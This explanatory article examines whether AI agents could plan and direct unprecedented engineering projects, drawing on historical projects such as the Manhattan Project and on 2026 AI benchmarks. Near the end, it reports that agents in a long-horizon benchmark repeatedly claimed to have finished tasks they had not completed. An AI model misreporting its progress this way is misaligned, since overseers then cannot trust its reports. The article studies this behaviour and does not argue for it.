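# Whether AI systems can plan and direct engineering projects that have no precedent

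## What a first-of-its-kind engineering project is, and what directing one involves

A first-of-its-kind engineering project is one whose central design or process nobody has built and operated before, so its planners have no record of comparable projects to guide them. The first nuclear reactor and the first crewed Moon landing were both such projects. Directing one involves deciding what the machine must do, dividing up the work, predicting how untried parts will behave, and coordinating many people and suppliers while much is still unknown. Whether an AI system could do that job has become a practical question because language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text and computer code in response to instructions) now work on engineering tasks for hours and produce a finished design.

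A finished design is weak evidence that an AI system can direct a project without precedent. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (2026) describes The AI Engineer, a system that couples a language model to engineering software. It designed the floating foundation of a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. The China Classification Society, which checks marine structures against technical rules, gave the design an Approval in Principle, which is an early judgement on a concept and not a permit to build. This is a real achievement, but people had chosen the problem, and the software tested every proposal against physics calculations and codified limit states, the written conditions past which a structure counts as failed. The system finished only when the design passed a check that the developers had calibrated against real regulatory benchmarks. A project without precedent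 has no such check, so someone has to work out what would count as passing.

Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare models, have a related weakness, because a model's score can depend on how much of the answer already exists. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) gives models several hours to design analog circuits. The model DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 78.0% of its attempts within six hours when it had a library of reference circuits that matched the tasks exactly, and 59.3% without the library, a difference of 28 passes in 150. With the library, the model still had to size the components, but it no longer had to find the circuit. The study treats this gain as an upper bound on the benefit of reuse, since in practice the nearest available circuit only approximates the one an engineer wants.

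### Degrees of novelty

*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) distinguishes between a product maker's knowledge of the components and knowledge of the architecture, which is how the components work together. Its example is a ceiling fan, whose components are the blade, motor, guard, controls and housing. An innovation can change the ideas behind the components, the links between them, both or neither. Adding one industrial step to this scheme gives a usable scale.

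1. A variant of a known product. The fan gets a better blade or a stronger motor.
2. A port to a new process. A working design moves to a different manufacturing process, so its dimensions change while its scheme stays. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 ported an existing analog-to-digital converter, a circuit that turns a voltage into a number. It met the specification sooner, and in a smaller area, than when it started from the specification alone.
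3. A new combination of known parts. Henderson and Clark's nearest case is the telephone whose analog dialling device gives way to a digital one. As far as the new device simply fits where the old one sat, the rest of the telephone stays as it was.
4. A new architecture. A portable fan has much the same parts as a ceiling fan, but motor and blade now sit together in a small housing in the room, and the size of the motor, the dimensions of the blade and the weight of the housing affect one another in ways that the maker of ceiling fans never had to consider.
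5. A new physical principle. Central air conditioning cools with compressors and refrigerants, which bring whole technical disciplines that a fan maker does not have.

Henderson and Clark measured novelty against what one firm knows, so air conditioning is radical for the fan maker even if another company has sold it for decades. A first-of-its-kind project has to be new to everybody. A machine that uses a physical principle for the first time clearly qualifies, and variants and ports clearly don't. Whether combinations and architectures qualify depends on whether the old data still predict how the new thing behaves. There is no sharp line, and Henderson and Clark call their own distinctions "matters of degree".

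New architectures are easy to underrate because every part looks familiar. In the mid-1970s Xerox faced competitors with much smaller copiers that needed little new science. Although Xerox had invented the core technologies, it took almost eight years to bring out a competitive machine and lost half its market share in that time. Henderson and Clark argue that knowledge of how parts interact becomes built into a firm's routines, which makes it hard for people to notice when that knowledge is no longer true.

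Placing a design on such a scale can take more than checking whether it has appeared before. *Delta-Seeker* (2026) describes a search for new power-converter circuits that produced some designs absent from its training data. When the researchers reduced two of these to their equivalent circuits, both turned out to be a known buck converter (a standard circuit that steps a voltage down) with three inductors in parallel. The search had usefully repaired a defective parent circuit, but it had not found a new kind of converter.

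*TasteVal* (2026) sorts machine-learning experiments proposed by models into four levels of novelty: tuned, composed from published pieces, modified in at least one piece, or invented. It labelled 540 proposals from 18 models and counted none as invented. Novelty also doesn't guarantee quality. In *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), a test of models as computer architects, the only design that qualified as novel performed 0.91 times as well as LRU, a decades-old rule for what a computer's fast memory should discard. That result comes from a single run, and another language model did the labelling, so it is more an illustration than a finding.

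### From need to operation

Engineering programmes follow a roughly fixed order, which a portable fan can illustrate. They start with a need. In this case, someone cannot sleep in a hot bedroom. Engineers turn the need into testable requirements for how much air the fan moves per minute, how loud it is at the pillow, and its price. They then choose an architecture, which divides the product into parts and fixes the interfaces. These are the agreed boundaries where parts meet, and they specify dimensions, loads, signals and timing. In detailed design, engineers decide each part's shape, material and tolerances.

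Integration then joins the parts and reveals faults that no part has on its own, such as a housing that resonates at the motor's speed. Verification checks the design against the written requirements. Validation checks whether the product does what its users need, since the fan may stay under its decibel limit and still keep someone awake with its ticking. Operation comes last and produces a record of wear, misuse and repair that the designers of the next fan will use.

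*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) names the V-model among the established engineering processes. The model draws this sequence as a letter V, with the left arm running down from the need to the detailed design and the right arm climbing from single parts through integration to validation. Each level on the left is paired with the test that checks it: part drawings with part tests, and the original need with validation. Ideally, engineers write each test when they write the need, requirement or design it checks. Novelty is expensive in this sequence because a mistake in the need or the requirements is tested last, after the team has built everything that depends on it. Earlier models of a familiar product have usually exposed such mistakes, but a new product has no earlier models.

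Technology readiness levels measure how mature a technology is. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived the first scale in 1974 with seven levels, and the agency adopted a nine-level scale in the 1990s. In NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, level 1 means someone has observed and reported the basic principles, level 3 means analysis and experiment have provided a proof of concept, and level 4 means a rough working assembly (a "breadboard") functions in a laboratory. Level 7 requires a prototype that works in its real operating environment, and level 9 requires a successful mission.

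NASA requires documented test performance that agrees with analytical predictions before a technology can leave any level from 4 to 8, so a prototype that works for reasons its builders did not foresee may not qualify. Level 4 also requires hardware that someone has built and operated, so a design that exists only in files and simulations cannot get past level 3, however good it is. A machine made of mature parts is not itself mature if the architecture that joins them is new.

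### What the director decides

Specialists do most of the work in the V-model, but a few decisions stay with the programme's director. The first is what to attempt, which includes the choice of product, how ambitious the performance target is, and which parts, if any, may be new. A director who allows one untried subsystem and requires proven parts everywhere else makes the project much easier.

Directing such a project also involves deciding what to test first. The most valuable early test is usually of the assumption that would make the whole project fail if it were false, provided it can be tested without much time or money. Teams tend to choose tests they already know how to run, so someone has to make sure they also run the uncomfortable one.

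Deciding when to change course means interpreting ambiguous results. A prototype that cracks may have a bad weld or a bad concept, and fixing the weld and carrying on is ruinous if the concept was at fault. It is also hard to stop testing, because another round could always add a little more certainty. Someone must eventually give the sign-off, the formal decision that a design has passed its checks and can be built. Someone must also be able to abandon the project, which is hard after people have worked on it for years.

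Benchmark designers decide nearly all of this before the test begins. They pick the task, write the checks and set the time limit. A model that concluded the specification was a mistake would score zero, though it might well be right.

### Agents, harnesses and context windows

Most AI systems in current engineering trials are agents, which are language models that work towards a goal by using tools in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software (such as a flight simulation) runs it, and the model reads the output and decides on the next command. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called the harness.

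*RocketSmith* (2026) describes a harness for designing high-powered rockets and 3D-printing their parts. A person types the first request and any later ones into a terminal. The harness has six subagents, each with a limited job. One lays out the project's files and sets the scope of the others. Three have instructions for particular programs: a flight simulator, a geometry tool, and software that prepares parts for the printer. The fifth manages the hand-off from flight simulation to geometry and considers whether the parts suit the manufacturing method. The sixth runs the display. The developers chose this structure, which resembles that of a small engineering office, so the model did not have to devise it.

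One reason for such a division is to save room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Otten and colleagues regard this limit as a barrier wherever a task requires reasoning across long, interdependent documents, as most of systems engineering does. Problems can start before the window is full. *Context Operations to Architecture Modelling Output from Large Language Models* (Marini and Krus, 2026) collects evidence that recall weakens as the input grows, and that models use material in the middle of a long input less reliably than material at either end. Marini and Krus know of no work on how these effects play out in engineering design, and some of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, so it is uncertain how strongly the effects apply to current models. But a programme that runs for years produces far more drawings, test reports and minutes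 than any window holds, so what an agent can take into account about its own project depends on what the harness stores and returns to it.

### Levels of AI involvement

Otten and colleagues grade the autonomy of language models on a four-step scale based on the levels for self-driving cars. In the assisted and guided modes, a human is in charge. In the supervised mode, the AI leads while people watch, and in the fully automated mode, nobody reviews the output before use. The scale applies to one use at a time, such as writing a set of requirements or preparing test cases, so it doesn't show how much of the whole programme the AI handles. A coarser division into three levels is more useful for that.

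At the lowest level, the AI does tasks under a human plan, though it may do them with great independence. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, the porting run reached sign-off with no human intervention, but people had picked the circuit, written the specification and supplied the reference design.

At the middle level, the AI owns the plan while humans approve it and build the product. *RocketAgent* (2026) comes close. One agent keeps the overall plan for the preliminary design of a liquid-rocket thrust chamber, the part of the engine where the propellants burn, and uses specialised skills for work ranging from requirements to physics simulations. When the design changes, the system invalidates results based on the old version and holds back work that depends on them. It stopped doing this when the revision checks were switched off, which suggests that the behaviour came from the harness rather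 than the model's own judgement. The agent's control of the plan was also limited, because it chose its next steps from those the system permitted.

At the highest level, the AI has a budget and the authority to direct the programme. It orders hardware, commissions tests, instructs people and suppliers, and can cancel the whole programme. Preliminary design in software involves almost none of this. This is the only level at which the AI decides what to attempt and when to stop. An agent that only owns a plan can propose abandoning a project, but a human can refuse.

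### Criteria for judging the evidence

Five facts about a demonstration determine how much it bears on the question: how novel the thing built was, who set the requirements, who checked the result, whether anyone physically built it, and how often humans intervened. A demonstration can be strong on some of these and weak on others, as the floating wind foundation shows. Its design was new, but only modestly so, because regulatory benchmarks and human-optimised designs already existed for that class of structure. The system received the requirements in ordinary language and turned them into a structured specification, which is much less than deciding what to require. The checking was stronger than in most cases, because an outside body examined the design after it had passed the system's own check. But an Approval in Principle requires no hardware, so it is not evidence of how the foundation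 behaves at sea.

Human intervention is the hardest of the five to count because people can help before the run begins. A report of zero interventions therefore means little unless it also lists what people prepared beforehand. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* is unusually explicit about this preparation. Humans stayed outside the loop, but they first supplied a specification, a designer's comment, standard text for checkpoints, an area target and, for the porting run, a reference design. In ATLAS, another attempt to have agents design the same type of converter, experts prepare a literature database and templates, then check each agent's behaviour and repair the test set-ups during the work.

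## How people have run projects without precedent

People have finished many first-of-their-kind projects, and an AI system should be compared with their record. That standard is lower than one might expect. Planners of new kinds of chemical plant usually underestimated the cost and overestimated the output. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, had no complete route to a bomb a year before it tested one. An AI director would therefore need to do roughly as well as the people who ran these projects, which does not require foreseeing everything.

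### What newness costs

The best numbers come from the process industries. In *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) analysed 44 plants in the United States and Canada for RAND, an American research organisation. Thirty-four companies supplied private records, and the researchers asked them not to pick a plant just because it had gone wrong. Most of the plants had a process step, machine, raw material or jump in scale that earlier plants lacked, but the researchers kept some standard plants as a baseline.

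The study compared 106 cost estimates for 40 of the plants with their final costs, after removing the effects of inflation, strikes, bad weather, new regulations and changes to what the plant would make. Companies expected estimates from the research stage to be within 40% of the final cost, but on average these estimates were only 49% of it. The average rose as the designs became more definite, reaching 78% when the owner had to decide whether to pay for a full design. Even the last estimates, which companies expected to be within 5%, averaged 93%. Outside causes that people often blame, such as inflation and regulation, accounted for only about a quarter of the average underestimate.

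Most of the remaining error was predictable. Merrow and colleagues fitted an equation for R, the estimate divided by the actual cost:

R = 1.122 − 0.00297N − 0.02125I − 0.01137S + 0.00111K − dP

- N is the percentage of the estimated cost that goes into technology nobody has used commercially.
- I rates, from 0 to 5, how much trouble the build-up of impurities caused during development.
- S is the number of process steps.
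- K is the percentage of three cost items (land, initial stocks and staff hired before opening) that the estimate includes.
- P runs from 2, for a project with a finished design and a well-studied site, to 8, for one with neither. Its weight d is 0.0401 if someone has demonstrated the process at or near commercial scale, and 0.0636 if the process is still in research.

A hypothetical plant has six steps, a P of 6, and an estimate that covers one of the three cost items. If half the money goes into unproven technology, the impurity rating is 3, and the process is still in research, then R is 0.50, so the plant will probably cost twice its estimate. With proven technology and no impurity problems, R is 0.85 and the overrun is about 18%.

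The equation accounts for 83% of the variation among the 106 estimates. That is a very good fit, but equations fit the data that produced them better than they fit new cases, and many of these estimates came from the same plants. The researchers advised companies to refit the equation to their own past projects before relying on it.

One of their results fits poorly with Henderson and Clark's warning about new architectures. The number of proven steps that a plant combined for the first time had almost no correlation with cost error (−0.12, which could easily be chance). In these plants, at least, estimators misjudged new parts far more than new combinations of old parts.

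Output was worse. Owners normally plan on 85 to 95% of a plant's design capacity. Of the 43 plants with production records, 22 were still below 85% in months 7 to 12 after start-up, and nearly a quarter were below about 50%. Output tended to fall as the number of new steps rose (a correlation of −0.67), and was less closely related to the share of money spent on new technology (−0.33). This makes sense, because even an inexpensive step can stop the whole plant if it fails. Output also depended on whether the plant handled solid materials. Merrow and colleagues found no relationship between building a pilot plant and either cost error or output, but missing data hampered that comparison, so it doesn't show that pilot plants are useless.

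The researchers calculated that a hypothetical shale-oil plant running at 50% of capacity, rather than 85%, would have to sell its oil for over $60 a barrel instead of under $40 to earn a 15% return.

Much of this trouble came from unknown unknowns, factors that affect the outcome but that nobody on the project has thought to list. They tend to look obvious afterwards, and Merrow and colleagues give "Everybody knows that stuff turns into concrete" as a typical remark. Their equation cannot identify any of these problems in advance, but it predicts fairly well how much they will cost in total, using facts that planners can know or estimate early in development.

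### The dispute over unique projects

Reference-class forecasting is the practice of predicting a project's outcome from the outcomes of other projects. Its best-known advocate is Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, and *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) presents the method and its first practical use. The planner collects past projects similar enough to be informative, looks at how far each one missed its budget, and decides where the new project belongs in that range. If four in five comparable tunnels overran by 40% or less, a planner who will accept a one-in-five risk of overspending adds 40% to the estimate, without needing to know why tunnels overrun.

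Flyvbjerg thinks planners reject this method far too readily. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), he defines uniqueness bias as the tendency of planners and managers to see their projects as singular, and he attributes it to the non-standard technologies and designs that new projects often use. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) uses the term localism bias for the related mistake of assuming that something new to one place, such as a city's first metro, is new to the world.

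Flyvbjerg's *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) describes a railway whose forecasters claimed it could not be compared with other projects. Flyvbjerg agrees that every railway has its own ground and location. But he argues that railways are still statistically similar, because they are very likely to exceed their budgets and attract fewer passengers than promised, and that a statistical forecast needs only this similarity. The British government requires corrections based on such data for transport projects.

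Flyvbjerg also cites research in which managers who saw their projects as unique performed significantly worse than others. He thinks the belief itself hurts performance, because managers who expect to learn nothing from other projects don't look at them. He may well be right, but difficult projects also look more unusual and would go worse under any manager, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the belief is the cause.

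The opposing argument is that some projects involve so many unknowns that the outcomes of earlier projects are no help. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, recounts a meeting in October 1942 at which Leslie Groves, the director of the Manhattan Project, asked the scientists how accurate their estimate was of the nuclear material a bomb would need. He expected an error of 25 or 50%. They told him they were probably right within a factor of ten, so an estimate of 100 pounds could mean anything from 10 to 1,000. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for between ten and a thousand guests. Records of earlier factories would not have narrowed that range.

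The RAND study suggests a way to reconcile these positions. It compared plants that made different products by different processes according to how much of each plant was new. A project with no predecessor can still belong to the class of very new projects. The record of that class gives its director reason to expect a large overrun and a bad first year, but doesn't show what will go wrong or what to do about it. The record also makes the odds look better than they are, because only finished plants have a final cost. An earlier phase of the same research covered ten energy plants. The owners of all ten had to raise their estimates sharply, only four of the plants were built, and three of those ran poorly.

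### Fixed plans, revision and rival approaches

A director who expects trouble without knowing its form still has to choose a way of working. Pich, Loch and De Meyer (2002), in *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management*, describe a project by a short formula:

payoff = Π(M(ω, A), A)

The state of the world, ω, includes everything that might influence the project. A is the network of activities the team carries out, M is the causal map from the world and the activities to a result, and Π is the payoff, meaning the value of that result given the activities it took. If the team knows ω and M well enough, planning means finding the A with the highest payoff.

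To know the possible events and their causes well enough, a team needs a list of events so detailed that no finer distinction would change the payoff, and a causal map that doesn't rule out anything that can really happen. Unknown unknowns violate these conditions because the team is unaware of an event or a cause that matters. Complexity can also violate them when so many parts interact that nobody can work out the effect of a change.

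A fixed plan is right when both conditions hold, even if much remains uncertain. Pich and colleagues give the example of a cruise ship under construction at Saint-Nazaire. Hundreds of subcontractors work on it at once, but the builders know the major risks and can manage with schedules and reserves of time and money. A fixed plan can also include prepared responses, such as drying the soil if it turns out to be wet. A company that prepared building land at Ladera Ranch in California had thought of all the events it faced, but there were too many combinations of soil type and moisture to write out every response beforehand, so it met weekly to work them out.

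Sometimes the same company dug up prehistoric ruins or found a rare species. No prepared response applied, so the team had to rethink the project and plan again. This approach, trial and revision, suits projects where the team can learn cheaply and has time to do so. It requires flexible contracts, partners who tolerate surprises, and judging managers by how well they solved problems, since the original targets may no longer be relevant.

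The remaining option is to run rival approaches in parallel and keep the best one. It suits urgent projects in which learning is slow or expensive, and complex ones in which nobody can rank the candidates in advance. Car makers, for example, develop several concepts into complete prototypes. Pich and colleagues recommend rewarding every team for overall success, because no team can control whether its candidate wins, and teams that compete for a prize have little reason to share what they find.

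They also admit that nobody has precise rules for choosing among these strategies. In practice, a director mixes the strategies and can also change the problem. For example, replacing a new technology with a proven one allows a fixed plan to work for that part of the project.

### The Manhattan Project

In the 1950s, economists at RAND were already citing the Manhattan Project as the model for pursuing several approaches in parallel. When the project began, physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium atom, releasing energy and more neutrons that could split other atoms. A weapon required enough of a material that could sustain this chain reaction and a device that would bring the material together fast enough, and nobody had made either.

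The two candidate materials were uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium and is extremely hard to separate because its mass differs only slightly from that of the rest. Plutonium is easier to separate because it can be done chemically, but scientists first had to make it in nuclear reactors, and they had only microscopic amounts to study.

Groves and his advisers pursued both. For uranium they built an electromagnetic separation plant and a gaseous-diffusion plant. James Conant, one of the programme's scientific leaders, had warned that discarding a method early might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, most of the effort went into a gun that would fire one piece of material into another. A small group worked on implosion, in which explosives crush a core evenly from all sides, and an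 even smaller one studied a fusion bomb for the longer term. The project also skipped the pilot stage and designed its factories while the science was unfinished. Lenfle thinks that with more time its leaders would probably have done more basic research first, so urgency was the real justification for the duplication.

The plan began to fail in the spring of 1944. Neither uranium process was enriching the material enough. In April, Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor and found that the atoms split spontaneously at five times the rate of earlier samples, which had come from a particle accelerator. In a gun, such plutonium would start reacting before the two pieces met, and the bomb would fizzle. By July the result was beyond doubt, and the project had neither enough enriched uranium for a gun bomb nor a workable design for a plutonium bomb.

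The physicists had identified spontaneous fission early and were measuring it, so the problem was not, strictly speaking, an unknown unknown. They mistakenly expected material from one source to behave like material from another, which is a more ordinary error and perhaps a more instructive one.

Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, was able to reorganise the laboratory around implosion within two weeks because a small group had been working on it since the start. He had also suggested to Groves that thermal diffusion, a separation method the project had discarded, might enrich uranium slightly and so provide better feed for the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental unit. By April 1945 the project had settled on running thermal diffusion, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation in series, in that order. Los Alamos froze the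 implosion design around the end of February, and Groves reluctantly approved a full test despite its cost. The test succeeded on 16 July 1945.

Lenfle argues that earlier writers drew too simple a lesson from this by describing parallel approaches as a race in which the manager eventually picks the winner. On the uranium side, no single method won. The project succeeded after its leaders added a method halfway through and used the output of some methods as input for their former rivals. This is a single case, and people study it because it worked. It also had wartime priority and more money than most project directors ever get.

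### Polaris and PERT

Like the Manhattan Project, Polaris, the US Navy's programme for a submarine-launched nuclear missile, has a reputation as a radical innovation. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* (Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil, 2016) argues that the two projects were quite different. The managers of Polaris concentrated on controlling the design process, whereas those of the Manhattan Project explored different solutions simultaneously. The paper attributes this difference to the structure of the knowledge available to each project.

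The Navy developed PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, for Polaris in the late 1950s. Planners list every activity and note which ones must finish before others can start. For each activity they estimate an optimistic duration a, a most likely duration m and a pessimistic duration b, and take (a + 4m + b)/6 as the expected duration. An engine test with estimates of 2, 4 and 12 months has an expected duration of 5 months. The longest chain of dependent activities, called the critical path, determines the finishing date, so managers can see which delays matter. This is very useful when a programme has thousands of tasks, because nobody can keep track of all the dependencies unaided.

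As Pich and colleagues explain, PERT lets the durations of activities vary but keeps the network of activities fixed, so planners who use it must assume they have already thought of everything that needs doing. A PERT chart of Los Alamos in March 1944 would have shown the remaining work on the plutonium gun, with dates, but no branch on which the laboratory abandoned the gun. PERT can help people coordinate the development of a design they basically understand, but it cannot help them find the design or show them that it is wrong.

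Missile and spacecraft projects needed more than good schedules. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes Lenfle and a co-author, who write that the first ballistic missile projects also combined trial and error with parallel trials. They add that experienced project managers react to this with distaste. NASA also pursued rival approaches when it developed the Apollo lunar module.

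### The arithmetic of parallel approaches

In *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, written in the late 1960s, Abernathy and Rosenbloom gave three reasons to continue more than one approach: better information for the final choice, options that stay open, and insurance against a bad outcome. The value of the insurance is easy to calculate. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For five attempts at 30% each, that is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%.

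Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose all five depend on one assumption that has a 25% chance of being false, and all five fail if that assumption is false. If each attempt still has a 30% chance of success overall, its chance when the assumption holds is 0.30/0.75, or 40%. The chance of at least one success is then 0.75 × (1 − 0.6^5), or 69%.

| Attempts at 30% each | Independent | Sharing the assumption |
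|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 48% |
| 3 | 66% | 59% |
| 4 | 76% | 65% |
| 5 | 83% | 69% |
| 10 | 97% | 75% |

The gains shrink quickly in both columns, which agrees with RAND's early research. According to Lenfle, that research concluded that trials beyond the first three or four add little. In the right-hand column, the chance of success also cannot exceed 75%, however many attempts the director funds.

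Adding one attempt that avoids the shared assumption raises the chance of success more than adding any number that rely on it. If four attempts share the assumption and a fifth does not, and each has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. At Los Alamos, implosion was the attempt that avoided the shared assumption, since the uranium and plutonium guns both depended on gun assembly. The number of attempts is therefore a poor measure of a portfolio, especially for AI systems, because five agents running on one language model could easily share an assumption that none of them writes down. If an AI system could discard weak candidates by simulation, the remaining ones would have better odds and it might need fewer of them, but a simulation that contained the same false assumption would not reject any candidate for relying on it.

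Testing the shared assumption early improves the odds of success only if the director has an alternative that doesn't depend on it and enough time left to complete it if the assumption proves false.

### What a director has to be able to do

The record of these projects gives a fairly specific list of abilities.

1. Estimate how much of the project is new, and correct the budget and the expected output for it, even when every item in the detailed estimate looks reasonable.
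2. Find the past projects that are comparable in the respect that matters, and resist the idea that an unfamiliar project has none.
3. Judge whether the list of things that could happen is good enough for a fixed plan. The answer can differ from one part of the project to another.
4. Choose alternatives that would fail for different reasons, and keep at least one unfashionable option alive with a small team.
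5. Commit money before the proof is in when time is short, while knowing which commitments depend on which guesses.
6. Believe a measurement that ruins the plan. Los Alamos spent about three months checking the plutonium result and then gave up its main design for that material.
7. Reorganise people and equipment around a new plan, including by combining approaches that began as competitors.
8. Pay for an expensive test of the whole device when calculation leaves too much doubt, as Groves did against his own inclination.

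## Planning over long horizons and recovering from errors

When the plutonium gun failed, the leaders of Los Alamos had to notice that their plan was wrong, drop it and make another. An AI director would have to do the same, probably many times, while keeping track of everything that had depended on the old plan. The agents of 2026 can plan and revise for hours when they get external feedback on whether their work is right. They are much worse at noticing errors that produce no warning, which are common in projects without precedent.

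### How an agent plans

Most agents work in a loop that *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) traces to ReAct, a 2023 method in which the model writes down its reasoning before each action. For example, an agent asked to make a portable fan quieter might split the job into finding the source of the noise, changing the part responsible, and checking that the fan still moves enough air. If it suspects the blade but a simulation points to the housing, it drops its idea for a new blade and works on the housing. In Reflexion, another 2023 method, the model also writes down what it thinks went wrong after a failed attempt and reads these notes before trying again. What it learns is stored only in the notes, because the model itself doesn't change.

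An agent needs notes once its work outgrows the context window. The harness can summarise older steps or keep files that the agent searches later. In Context-Folding, which Albayaydh and colleagues also describe, the agent opens a side branch for a subtask and keeps only a short summary when it finishes. Summaries can leave out important details. An agent that notes "blade test passed", but not that the test used a lighter motor, may later build on a result that no longer holds. RocketAgent's revision checks guard against such mistakes.

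In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,547 papers on long-running agents and criticise the field for confusing task length with context window size and with memory. A task's horizon is the number of successive decisions it takes. An agent with a small window can complete a very long task if its harness summarises well. Even an enormous window gives a model no lasting memory if every session starts blank. The survey reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, but how much of this ability comes from the model and how much from the harness is still an open problem.

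Chen and colleagues sorted the papers into planning, memory, execution and recovery, training, evaluation, and a final category for theory and safety. Their first search found only ten papers on theory and safety, so they searched for more. The counts are rough because one person did the sorting, mostly by keyword rules, but far more people still seem to be building long-running agents than explaining why they fail.

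### Classical planners and Kambhampati's critique

Before language models, planning in AI mostly meant search. A classical planner starts from a description of the current state, the goal and every available action, including what each action requires and what it changes. Mounting a motor, for example, requires a motor and a housing, and results in a mounted motor. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. If the description is correct, the plan is guaranteed to be correct, whereas no language model offers that guarantee.

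However, a classical planner needs a complete description before it can begin. Pich and colleagues call this the causal map M, and nobody has it for a first-of-its-kind project. A classical planner at Los Alamos would have produced a valid plan for the plutonium gun, as a PERT chart would have, even though the gun would not have worked.

Language models can start without such a description because they have absorbed a loose knowledge of what actions do. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, argued that this knowledge falls short of planning. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), which he wrote with colleagues, argued that language models produce plausible plans by approximate recall and cannot reliably check them. Models that could solve some block-stacking puzzles did far worse when researchers renamed the objects and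 actions, although the logic stayed the same. The paper proposed letting the model suggest plans while external checkers test them and report the problems they find, until a plan passes.

Results from that period fit the argument. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips under many constraints at once, Albayaydh and colleagues report that GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan 0.6% of the time. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and the best combination of a reasoning model with formal checkers reached about 65%.

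Later results have seriously weakened the claim that language models can't plan. Kambhampati's own group found later in 2024 that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, solved nearly all the ordinary block puzzles and about half of the disguised ones, and current models carry out jobs with dozens of dependent steps. The remedy of having other software check what a model proposes has held up much better, and nearly every engineering system described so far uses it, from the floating wind foundation to the analog circuits. But it requires a sound checker, which a project without precedent doesn't have at the start.

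### The arithmetic of compounding errors

Checking matters so much because the chance of at least one error grows with every step. If each step of a plan fails with probability e, independently of the others, all n steps succeed with probability (1 − e)^n. At 5% error per step, all 200 steps of a plan succeed with probability 0.95^200, or about 0.00004.

Suppose that checks catch and repair a share c of the errors. The error rate falls to e(1 − c), and the chance of success rises to (1 − e(1 − c))^n. The 200-step plan then succeeds 37% of the time if checks repair 90% of errors, and 90% of the time if they repair 99%.

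| Steps, at 5% error each | No checks | 90% caught and repaired | 99% caught and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 90% | 99% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 2,000 | effectively 0 | 0.004% | 37% |

Making the agent more careful helps much less than checking its work. Without checks, halving its error rate to 2.5% per step raises the chance of completing 200 steps to only 0.6%. If a plan is ten times as long, the checks must miss a tenth as many errors per step to keep the same chance of success.

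All these figures assume that errors are independent, but real errors cluster, which sometimes helps. If 5% of projects go wrong at every step and the rest at none, the average error rate is still 5%, but 95% of the projects succeed. Clustering hurts when the check contains the same mistake as the work. Suppose one project in five rests on a false assumption that its checks also rely on. Even if the checks catch 99% of all other errors, the 200-step plan succeeds only 0.8 × 0.90, or 72%, of the time, and better checking of everything else cannot raise this above 80%.

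The formula also holds only if repair is always possible. An agent can rewrite a file in seconds, but a director who finds an error after the factory is built may not have the money or time to rebuild it.

### Where long runs go wrong

Researchers can measure how well agents catch their own errors. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 77 command-line tasks, with three hours for each. Software graded the work every 30 minutes on a scale from 0 to 1, with credit for partial progress. In 30 of the tasks, the agent had to reconstruct a working scientific or engineering program from six examples of its behaviour, and the reconstruction also had to give the right results in three hidden cases. The other 47 tasks ranged from repairing a climate-data analysis to getting the layout of a small processor through sign-off.

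GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did best, with an average score of 0.69. It scored at least 0.95 on 37 of the 77 tasks, compared with 32 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Its lead came from the reconstruction tasks, which involve reproducing something that already works. Astra scored at least 0.95 on 24 of those 30 tasks, but on only 13 of the other 47, one fewer than Sol. Novelty alone may not explain this gap, because the two groups also involve different kinds of work and few of the 47 tasks call for anything new.

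On those 47 tasks, Astra's average score rose only slightly with extra time, from 0.53 after one hour to 0.56 after three. The main obstacle was repair. Of the nine tasks on which no model scored above 0.2, eight required the agent to find and fix faults in an existing analysis. In 65 runs, mostly on games and puzzles, the agent finished clearly below a score it had already reached because later actions damaged earlier work.

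The agents were also poor judges of whether they had finished. When an agent reported that it was done, the harness checked the work and, if it failed, made the agent continue. Astra first reported completion after a median of seven minutes, and on tasks it never solved, it reported completion an average of 24 times. Across all models, 92% of completion reports came from runs that never passed. The harness did not penalize false reports, so agents may have made some of them just to get a check. But a harness that accepted the first report would have ended many of these runs with the task unfinished.

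Long runs are also expensive, because the harness resends a growing history at every step. Li and colleagues estimate that the third hour accounted for 51% of all spending and 21% of the solved tasks. They did not include any discount for text the model had already processed, so the late hours probably cost somewhat less than they estimate.

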